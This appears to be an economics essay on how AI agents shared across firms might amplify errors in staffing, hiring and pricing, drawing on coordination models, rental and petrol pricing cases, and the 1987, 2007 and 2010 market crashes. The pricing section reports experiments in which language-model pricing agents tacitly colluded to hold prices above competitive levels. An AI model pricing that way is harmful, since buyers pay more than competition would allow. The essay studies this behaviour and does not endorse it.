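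The Federal Reserve might find it difficult at present to respond to a collapse in demand. Fed governor Cook expects AI to keep adding to inflation for now and to reduce it modestly within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). A collapse in demand would not normally raise inflation, but if inflation were already rising, the Fed would be more reluctant to cut rates.

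The regional result also requires AI usage fees and saved salaries to be closely balanced. With everything else in the example unchanged, both equilibria exist only if the fees are between about 33.8% and 36.3% of an automated firm's sales. Below that range, every firm automates whatever the others do, and above it, every firm keeps its team. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily move firms out of the range, because in the model it also lowers the prices of competitors that sell purely AI-generated services, and the firms have to lower their own prices in proportion. Banerjee and Wang derive the range but don't estimate how many real firms fall inside it.

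Differences between firms can also remove the second equilibrium. Suppose the cost of working with a full team varies across the firms in the example, spread evenly over some range. Banerjee and Wang's extension to unequal firms implies that only one equilibrium exists if that range is wider than 10, which is just 5% of a full payroll. With a range of 20, the complementarity strength r would be 0.5, so firms' reactions would double a shared mistake but not make it permanent. A brief mistake could therefore plausibly cause a lasting slump mainly among very similar firms, or where rebuilding a team is expensive.

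### What shared agents could add

Replacing human managers with AI agents would not change the incentives in either model. But it could make firms' forecasts more alike and lead more firms to act on them at the same time.

In the layoff model with many firms, a shared forecast of weak demand wouldn't change how much firms automate, because a firm's best rate of automation doesn't depend on its sales. But if every agent overestimated the saving from AI by 0.1, firms would automate 80% of their tasks instead of 70%, and each would earn 0.04 less per task than if nobody had automated. Independent mistakes of the same size in both directions would leave average automation at 70%.

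In the regional model, by contrast, a firm uses its sales forecast to decide whether to keep its team. Suppose a thousand firms with teams would each sell 420 if they all kept them. Suppose also that their agents' forecasts have normally distributed errors, typically of 10%, and that all the firms decide at the same time. A firm automates if its forecast is below 400, which is too low by about 5% or more. If the errors are independent, about 320 firms automate. The other 680 are enough to keep sales above 400, so the 320 would gain by rebuilding their teams.

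If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range found in tests of language models, more than half of the firms automate in about one in five rounds of forecasts. Sales then really are below 400, so even an agent that forecast them perfectly would advise firms not to rebuild. Correlation can thus turn the same individual errors into a slump, but the one-in-five figure depends on every firm in the example being close to the point where it would switch.

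The assumption that all firms decide at once is just as important. If each firm can reorganize once every two years on average, at its own random date, a mistaken forecast that lasts a month can affect only about 4% of firms. The agents would probably correct the mistake long before half of the region's firms had acted on it. AI agents could remove this protection if they review staffing every week, or if many firms review their plans when the same supplier releases a new model. This would happen only where firms let the agents act quickly, and layoffs and recruitment would still take time.

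A common forecast could also help, if it led most of the automated firms to rebuild at the same time.

Firms can reach similar conclusions about staffing without AI agents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If he is right, similar agents acting for many firms would add to a tendency that managers already have.

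### How many people firms hire, and whom

Agents that plan how many people to employ affect total spending more than agents that rank applicants do. But a ranking tool shared by firms can do harm even when the number of jobs stays the same.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* gives an example with two firms that each hire a quarter of all applicants. Half of the applicants are highly productive, but the firms can't tell which ones. Each firm has an AI agent that can examine either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. Of the people hired, 73% are highly productive if one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, compared with 69% if both read the same type of document.

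The difference arises because applicants get a second chance when the firms read different documents. A productive applicant with an unimpressive CV may have a good letter, and gets a job if one of the firms reads it. When both firms read CVs, they both reject that applicant and go further down the same ranking to fill their places. The firms hire half of all applicants in both cases, so the number of people with jobs doesn't change. But 31% of the productive applicants end up without a job when the firms read the same documents, compared with 27% when they read different ones.

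This example builds on a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan about algorithmic monoculture. Ballestero and colleagues note that that paper and later research showed the problem to be much more general. Firms that use the same or similar algorithms can hire worse people as a group, even though no single firm uses a bad method.

A more accurate shared tool could make up for the loss, but only if the errors in the documents that both agents read were about 18% smaller than in the example. If the errors were 10% smaller, about 71% of the people hired would be highly productive, which is still fewer than with two different sources.

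Firms that use similar AI agents to screen job applicants could realistically all reject the same people. Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with one another more than human-resources professionals do when they evaluate CVs. This would harm the rejected applicants and the firms that hire less suitable people. It would reduce demand across the economy only indirectly, for example if less productive staff led firms to produce and pay less.

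### What has happened to jobs so far

Research and official statements so far suggest that AI has changed hiring in some occupations without causing widespread job losses. Campbell's *Barr* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Barr said AI had not yet had a material impact on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare for one. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), but also signs that it was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors.

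The clearest evidence of such a change is that unemployed workers in the United States are taking longer to find new jobs if they come from occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in these occupations since late 2022, particularly among young people, even though workers in them were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

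This looks more like firms hiring fewer people than like the mass layoffs in the two models. Hiring fewer people reduces the total wage bill, so it could have a similar but slower effect on other firms' sales. Shared screening is unlikely to be the main explanation. If firms rejected the same applicants but filled as many jobs as before, other people would find work faster, and unemployment across the occupation would not rise. Kaymak's comparison doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because firms may have had other reasons to hire less in those occupations.

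Income has also shifted from workers to owners, a change that worries Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Reuters reports that labour's share of US national income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. This could weaken demand if owners spend less of their income than workers do. But most of the decline can't be due to language models, since it began long before firms used them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a more specific sign of their mechanism would be firms' profits falling while they lay off large numbers of workers. They acknowledge that displacement had not reached the necessary scale when they wrote.

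The latest monthly figures don't show a collapse in demand either. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, whereas a slump would normally raise it. It fell partly because fewer people were working or looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) puts the fall in the labour force at 1 million over the year, and also reports that AI investment helped manufacturing to add jobs. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, less than inflation of 3.7%, so it bought slightly less than before.

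Economists drew opposite conclusions from this report. One, quoted by Carbonaro, called it a "shocker", while another, quoted by Rainey, called it "awesomely strong" because he thought the economy had almost run out of people to hire. Managers who followed different commentators could have made different hiring plans. Agents running on the same model might instead have given all their firms the same interpretation, right or wrong.

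## Pricing by algorithm and its effects beyond one market

Firms let software set prices long before they considered using it for hiring, so pricing offers the most evidence from real markets. Software can align the prices of competing firms in three ways. Rivals can buy it from one vendor that pools their private data. They can use separate programs that each learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Or their programs can be so similar that they respond identically to the same news about costs.

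When pricing algorithms pool data from several firms or learn not to undercut each other, the result is closer to collusion than to a coordination failure, because the firms gain. If the algorithms all react to news in the same mistaken way, the firms can lose along with their customers.

### Pooled data in the rental market

RealPage's rent-setting software is the best-known case of a shared vendor. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, stop surveying landlords for sensitive data, and remove or redesign features that limit price decreases (Real Estate News, 2025). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), RealPage could still train its models on data at least 12 months old, and the settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing. Landlords could therefore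 keep using one vendor's model, trained on the same history, and might still react similarly to the same news.

In a separate settlement, the property company Greystar agreed to avoid software that uses rivals' sensitive data and not to attend RealPage's meetings of competing landlords, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage*.

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a federal court had approved the settlements, but the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes the approval as preliminary. The settlements cover people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 on properties licensed to use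 the software. The settling companies deny wrongdoing.

Settlement sums don't measure how much rents rose, but the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated that coordination through software cost tenants in the affected apartments about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The cost was large for those tenants, but the total was only about 0.02% of US consumer spending that year.

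Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, arrived at a lower figure of about $25 a month. They found that a model in which the software's users maximize their joint profit fitted rents and occupancy better than one in which each landlord maximizes its own. They also found that in booms, landlords with the software charged more than other landlords and left more apartments empty, while in downturns they cut rents further and filled more apartments. So software that raises rents on average may still make them fall faster in a slump.

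### Petrol stations and online shops

The strongest field evidence on separate programs comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) couldn't observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to rivals. Stations that adopted the software might have had rising profits anyway, so the researchers used adoption across a brand to predict whether each of its stations would adopt.

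*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted the software, but not when only one did. Prices did not change in local monopolies. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because monopolists should also have gained if it had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026) cites a lower figure of 15% from the same study, perhaps because that figure covers a wider group of stations.

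A station's margin is a small part of the price of petrol. If a station keeps 8 cents of the €1.40 it charges for a litre, a 28% higher margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.6%, to what drivers pay.

Faster software can also raise prices without learning to hold back from undercutting rivals. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers that sell the same allergy drugs but change their prices at different speeds. The faster retailers charge less than the slower ones. But a slow retailer has little reason to post a low price if it expects a fast rival to undercut any price it posts, so all of them can end up charging more than if they were equally fast.

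Savagar and colleagues conclude that research has not settled whether algorithmic pricing raises prices overall. Adams and colleagues found that US firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, but their sales and employment also grew faster. Adams and colleagues can reproduce the higher markups in a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers, so higher markups alone do not show that rivals' programs have stopped competing.

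### How programs learn not to undercut

Laboratory work on the question grew quickly after Calvano and colleagues (2020) published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had two Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners described in the fund game, repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs could not communicate, yet they usually earned most of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. When one cut its price, the other cut too for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

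*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports a later experiment with four sellers that shows why such punishment works. The competitive price is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08 per period. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by charging the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less in each following period than if all four had kept the monopoly price, so two periods of punishment are enough to make the cut unprofitable.

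There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often outside the laboratory. Bichler and colleagues point to studies in which the high prices disappeared when the programs experimented more or when researchers moved trained programs to a new market. They also found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Some pricing programs set high prices because they misjudge demand. Bichler and colleagues describe an experiment by Hansen and others in which two learning programs sometimes tested price changes at the same time. If both raise their prices by 10%, each keeps most of its customers because its rival has raised its price too. Each program then estimates that customers hardly care about price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports a related result for programs that estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose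 the price that looks best. These errors are correlated in the sense used earlier, but here the firms profit from them.

Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4. They told the model to maximize long-run profit and gave it recent prices and its own earlier notes. It quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any hint that it should cooperate. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. The model's notes appeared to express concern about starting a price war.

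More recent experiments show how much the result depends on the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents running on DeepSeek's R1. Two agents told to care about long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level, and three priced 36% above it. The gap fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. With two agents, it was 7% when one could see less of the market's price history than the other. This fits the Justice Department's case against RealPage, which focused on data sharing.

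Having four sellers did not protect customers in Lee's experiment. Lee used the cheapest current models from four providers, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%. Copies of DeepSeek's model earned 24%, and copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned none. Sellers in markets with different models earned 31% on average, compared with 40% in markets with identical models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

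Agents can also keep prices high by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest. Those running on older models such as GPT-4 restricted output so much that prices in some cases reached at least twice the competitive level. Their investment decisions were much closer to the theoretical optimum, so poor calculation probably doesn't explain the low output.

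### When every seller makes the same pricing mistake

The failures in Lee's experiment are more relevant to slumps than the successful collusion is. In all 220 cases for each model, sellers running on Gemini started at a price of exactly 3.00 and sellers running on Claude at 2.50, even though the settings allowed random variation.

In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price settled at this opening level of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Lee's demand formula implies that 7% of potential customers buy at 3.00, compared with 98% at the competitive price. Each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as stable cooperation. Any seller that cut its price to 1.90 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about fifteen times as much. The sellers were therefore making the same mistake rather than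 failing to coordinate, and it lasted because the copies soon stopped trying other prices.

The GPT sellers failed differently. In 14 of 20 markets, their prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2 because each agent mainly tried to keep its price close to the others' and so followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

Staff at a real shop would step in if it lost more than 90% of its customers. Lee's agents also knew less than most firms do, since nobody told them how demand depended on price, and more capable models might have experimented more. But smaller mistakes of the same kind could go unnoticed, because if every rival's prices are 3% too high, each firm's market share looks normal.

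Direct tests of how agents respond to cost changes are rare. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers and then cut their costs by 30%. On average, one seller passed 56% of the saving on to buyers and the other passed on 44%. With the same demand formula, competing sellers free to choose any price would pass on about 94%. The comparison is rough because Tadigotla's sellers could change prices only in coarse steps. Nobody knows whether real firms' programs behave like this.

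### What would spread the problem to the whole economy

If two petrol stations stop undercutting each other, petrol becomes more expensive on one road. Drivers have less to spend on other things, the stations' owners have more, and total demand may hardly change. The stations also have no reason to match a bakery's prices. Pooled data and learned restraint can therefore affect the whole economy only if they occur separately in many markets. Shared reactions to news can affect many markets at once, because the same oil price forecast can affect a petrol station, a bakery and an airline on the same day.

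About a fifth of British consumer-facing firms use pricing algorithms. If those firms also made about a fifth of sales, and all raised their prices by 1.6%, as in the petrol example, consumer prices would rise by roughly 0.3%. Inflation would be higher while this happened but not afterwards, unless markups kept rising.

The loss of output can last longer. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1987), in *Monopolistic Competition and the Effects of Aggregate Demand*, explain this with a demand externality. In their model, many firms each sell a slightly different product, and total spending depends on how much people's money can buy. Suppose people spend $100 at an average price of $1, so they buy 100 units. If one firm in a thousand raises its price by 5%, the average price rises by 0.005% and the other firms lose almost nothing. If all thousand do, $100 buys only about 95 units. People would be better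 off overall if every firm cut its price, but no firm gains by cutting alone.

A central bank could respond by letting total spending rise to $105. But if the higher markups last, wages buy less, so some people choose to work less, and more spending cannot undo that. Higher markups also move income from workers to owners, which reduces demand if owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, as Waldstrøm (2026) finds in *Aggregate Demand and the Cyclical Distribution of Income*.

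### Why simultaneous price changes speed up inflation

Firms have traditionally changed their prices at different times, which slows inflation. Suppose costs rise by 8%, and one in four firms changes its prices each quarter. A firm that ignored its rivals would raise its price by the full 8%. But if each firm gives equal weight to its costs and to the current average price, so that the complementarity strength r is 0.5, the first firms to move raise their prices by only 4.6%, because the rest have not moved yet. The table shows how far the average price has risen.

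| Quarter | Staggered, firms ignore rivals | Staggered, r = 0.5 | All firms change at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

When all firms change prices together, none has to worry about being more expensive than the others, so they make the whole increase immediately. Software can cause this just by making price changes cheap enough to do every day. Savagar and colleagues cite evidence that the average time US retail prices stay fixed roughly halved in about a decade.

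The New York Fed economist Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, sets out how this works in a standard model of inflation. Let u be the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a quarter, and β the weight that firms give to the next quarter relative to this one. Leaving aside a factor for how firms' costs move together, the effect of costs on inflation is proportional to

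(1 − r)(1 − u)(1 − βu)/u.

With β at 0.99 and r at 0.5, this is 0.043 if firms change their prices once a year on average (u = 0.75). If they change them twice a year (u = 0.5), it is 0.25, almost six times as large. But pricing software may also make firms watch their rivals more closely, which raises r and slows the response. The two effects would cancel only if r rose to about 0.9. Lenzu considers the overall effect ambiguous, partly because easier price comparison could also make markets more competitive.

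Faster price changes let a central bank bring inflation down with a smaller loss of output. But they also remove the protection that staggered timing gives against shared mistakes, in pricing as in staffing. Suppose all firms' agents wrongly forecast the 8% rise in costs and correct the forecast a quarter later. By then, the average price is 8% too high if all firms change prices together, but only 1.1% too high if prices are staggered and r is 0.5. However, firms that change prices faster can also correct the mistake sooner, while those that change prices once a year must wait until their next turn.

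Savagar and colleagues explain that high inflation can lead to further inflation because firms change prices more often when it is high. Inflation may also weaken competition. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) reports simulations in which learning programs priced less competitively when their costs followed real countries' inflation, although they did not learn to punish price cuts reliably.

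### Faster price cuts in a slump

In Blanchard and Kiyotaki's model, a slump can begin when total spending falls and firms don't cut their prices. If spending falls from $100 to $90 and the average price stays at $1, people buy 90 units instead of 100. If all firms cut prices by 10%, people buy 100 again. Even a small cost of changing a price, such as staff time, can stop firms from cutting prices. Ball and Romer (1991), in *Sticky Prices as Coordination Failure*, showed that a price cut may be worth this cost only if other firms cut too, so two equilibria can exist, one where firms cut prices and one where they don't. Software that makes price changes almost free would remove this kind of coordination failure.

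Debt can reverse the benefit, as the economist Irving Fisher argued in 1933, during the Great Depression. A household that earns $50,000 and has $100,000 of debt owes two years' income. If prices and wages both fall by 10%, it earns $45,000 but still owes $100,000, or about 2.2 years' income. The lender gains as much as the household loses, but households in debt usually cut their spending by more than lenders raise theirs. Some borrowers also default, and banks that lose money on those loans lend less.

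Firms also delay investment when they expect prices to fall. If a firm can borrow at 2% but expects prices to fall by 3% a year, its loan costs about 5% in real terms. DeLong and Summers (1986), in *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*, argued that more flexible prices can make output less stable for this reason. The effect depends on firms expecting further cuts. If agents made the entire 10% cut within a week and firms expected no more, the real cost of borrowing would not rise in this way, but the burden of existing debts would jump at once.

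Faster price cuts are therefore most likely to end a slump when firms and households have little debt and the central bank can still lower interest rates. They are most dangerous when debts are large, interest rates are near zero, and firms share an overly pessimistic forecast that leads them to cut prices more than the fall in spending requires.

### Models and measurements for whole economies

*The Economics of AI Inference* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) explicitly includes algorithmic collusion in a macroeconomic model. It assumes that algorithms set 32% of the prices that firms change, and gives their degree of collusion a value of 0.20. The product of the two is 0.064, so in the model algorithmic pricing makes inflation respond 6.4% less to demand and 6.4% more to the cost of running AI models.

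These effects follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on pricing algorithms. The model assumes that algorithms hardly respond to changes in demand, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with pricing software responded more than those without it. The paper does use US data to estimate how strongly AI running costs affect inflation. The estimate is 0.087, but the paper's formula and settings imply about 0.016, so the estimate gives the model little support.

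*AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (Avaradi, Liu and Zhao, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, comes closest to measuring an effect. It compares US industries after unexpected interest rate changes between 2010 and 2019, using the share of pricing jobs that required AI skills as a measure of AI pricing. After a surprise increase of one percentage point in interest rates, prices in an industry with a share 1.7 percentage points above average fell by an extra 0.17% within two years. Avaradi and colleagues call this economically small, which is unsurprising because only about 3% of advertised pricing jobs required AI skills even in 2025.

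The result suggests that AI pricing speeds up price cuts when the central bank raises interest rates, but it doesn't show what happens to the economy as a whole. A comparison between industries leaves out anything that affects all of them equally, such as a fall in total demand. It also can't separate firms that react correctly to higher interest rates from firms that all make the same mistake. No study appears to have measured the effect of algorithmic pricing on a country's total output, employment or inflation.

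## What the crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010 show

Financial firms have used computers and fixed rules to trade for decades, and these automated traders have sometimes sold together. Three well-known cases are the stock-market crash of October 1987, a run of losses at computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. All three predate large language models, which researchers have studied as traders mainly in simulations.

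| Episode | What the sellers shared | Length of the steepest fall | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | A rule for selling shares as prices fell | One day | Central bank support and returning buyers |
| August 2007 | Holdings of the same shares | Three days | Most of the forced selling was over |
| May 2010 | Reactions to trading volume and falling prices | Four and a half minutes | Buyers returned after a five-second trading halt |

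### A shared selling rule in 1987

In the 1980s, many large investors used *portfolio insurance*, a formula meant to limit losses by moving money out of shares as prices fell. In October 1987, such formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares, according to Kohli, and a few institutions did much of the selling.

In a simple version of the rule, a fund chooses a floor that its value must not fall below, and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the gap between its value and the floor. Suppose a fund has $100 million, a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3. The gap is $20 million, so it holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the gap shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, but the fund still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million. In general, a fund with E in shares and a multiple of m sells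 (m − 1)Ex when prices fall by a fraction x.

One fund can do this safely, because other investors will buy its shares at close to the current price. When many funds do it, their sales push prices down and trigger the next round of sales. Suppose the insured funds together hold $75 billion of shares and use a multiple of 3. A 1% fall in prices makes them sell $1.5 billion. If sales of that size lower prices by another 0.5%, each round is half as large as the one before. The complementarity strength r is then 0.5, and the 1% fall becomes 2%. If buyers are scarce and the same sales lower prices by 1%, r is 1, and the rounds shrink only because the funds have fewer shares left to sell. For the single fund in the first example, a second 10% fall would lead to sales of $8.4 million instead of $12 million.

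On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurance probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The insured shares made up only a few per cent of the US market, and prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used its formulas. But other investors could not tell how much of the selling came from formulas, and some may have taken the selling as a sign of bad news about companies.

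US stock markets did not yet have a market-wide *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts or slows trading after a large move. The next morning, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow rose by about 6% that day and 10% the day after, but took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. US output kept growing, unemployment fell over the following year, and the next recession did not begin until July 1990. Because the Fed stepped in so quickly, nobody knows how much damage the crash would have done without it.

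### Shared holdings in August 2007

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 chose their shares with computer models. They bought shares they expected to do well and *sold short* an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, meaning they borrowed and sold those shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. But in the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost heavily, and the press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month. On the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began to mount, markets for shares, bonds and currencies were otherwise calm.

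Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy like those the funds used. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. It gained 5.92% on Friday and ended the week down only 0.43%.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce risk after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. It also had to buy back shares it had borrowed and sold, which raised the prices of shares that the other funds had bet against. Those funds lost money on both groups of shares and began closing their own positions, which moved prices further.

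Borrowing made the losses much worse. Over the three days, the simulated strategy lost 6.85%. A fund that used $25 million of its own money to support $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales would have lost $6.85 million, or more than a quarter of its capital. Funds that cut their positions to survive then missed part of Friday's recovery, which made some of their losses permanent.

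None of this required a mistaken forecast. Khandani and Lo ask readers to imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and selling short every share with an even one. The strategy involves no forecast about any company, but if one large fund abandoned it quickly, every other fund using it would lose money.

Popularity also made the real strategies riskier. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo blame this partly on competition, and argue that funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at other kinds of hedge fund. By 2007 far more money was following similar strategies, and more of it belonged to funds that losses on other investments could force to sell. Testing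 one AI agent by itself could miss this kind of risk, because it depends on how many others hold the same investments.

Khandani and Lo (2008) used the prices of individual trades to reconstruct the timing in a second paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They found signs that funds had been closing such positions since July, with a burst of selling on Monday 6 August between the market's opening and 1 p.m. From Wednesday, traders who normally make money by buying from hurried sellers seem to have pulled back, which left prices with less support. Prices rebounded without any exchange stepping in. Khandani and Lo think this happened because most of the forced selling was over, but they stress that all their evidence is indirect.

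A US recession began in December 2007, but these losses did not cause it. Trouble in mortgage lending and credit markets had started before the losses and may have forced the first fund to sell.

### Reactions to trading volume in May 2010

The flash crash is the best recorded of the three because US regulators could examine every trade. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) prints an edited summary of their report. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on the afternoon of 6 May. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held.

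The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded across the whole market in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in that minute, the program would sell 900, and it would sell more if trading increased. The designers presumably took heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

On 6 May 2010, much of the trading came from *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly but seldom hold much for long. They first bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell by about 3%. They then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The extra volume led an automated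 selling program to sell faster, even though few traders wanted to keep what it sold.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. It stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half of its order. It sold them without restarting the crash and finished at about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

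According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) in *The Flash Crash*, the halt began when a chain of automatic sell orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. No trades took place for five seconds, but traders could still place, change or cancel orders, which gave buyers time to come forward. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

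Kirilenko and colleagues also examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how much each traded and held, and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts bought and sold in response to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. Their programs had not malfunctioned, but the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000 as they absorbed small orders every day.

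A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once while other investors' orders to sell kept arriving. The exchange's halt, unlike these pauses, had stopped buyers and sellers together. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled all of them.

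The fall was too small to trigger the circuit breakers that covered the whole US market. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for large companies' shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. The five-second halt may deserve less credit than it usually gets, since buyers might have returned without it. But the timing is consistent with the halt having helped, and nothing else obvious changed at that moment. The main indices ended the day about 3% lower than the day before, and the crash had no visible effect on US output or employment.

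Hadfield and Koh used the flash crash as their example when they warned that copies of one agent could make correlated errors, but the crash only partly supports that warning. It began when one seller used a badly chosen program, and other traders' programs made it worse by reacting to the falling price. The regulators did not find many copies of a program making the same mistake.

### From share trades to jobs and factories

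The three episodes are better evidence that automated decisions can amplify a shock than that many agents will share a forecasting error. Firms' agents could amplify a shock in similar ways. Suppose every agent cuts payroll by 2% whenever sales fall by 1%, and a 1% cut in all firms' payrolls lowers sales by 0.3%. Each 1% cut in payrolls then leads to a further 0.6% cut, so an initial cut eventually grows to 2.5 times its original size. As with portfolio insurance, the rule amplifies the initial cut even if no agent forecasts anything.

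A market crash can correct itself in a way that a slump may not. When a share price falls well below what the company is worth, investors can profit by buying the shares, which helps raise the price. Those who bought on the Thursday of the 2007 episode could have made money on the Friday. In the hiring game, by contrast, the first firm to start hiring again loses money. The quick recoveries of 2007 and 2010 are therefore a poor guide to how long a slump would last.

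Traders can also undo their mistakes more easily. A fund that sells a share in error can buy it back minutes later, and in 2010 the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. A firm that lays off its engineers may find a year later that they have taken other jobs, and then have to pay to recruit and train replacements. A company that stops building a factory halfway may never recover what it spent.

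On the other hand, firms' decisions are usually slow enough for somebody to notice a mistake. The mutual fund company involved in the 2010 crash had made another very large sale within the previous year. Its staff entered some of those orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May 2010, the company sold the same number in 20 minutes. Markets were already under stress that day, so speed was probably not the only thing that mattered. But a layoff usually takes weeks to plan and carry out, which gives managers time to question the forecast behind it.

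Nobody can halt a wave of layoffs the way an exchange can halt trading, because layoffs don't happen in one place and no one has the authority to stop them all. Some laws slow them down. For example, US employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. But the rule delays each firm's layoffs separately, and workers who know they are about to lose their jobs may cut their spending before they leave.

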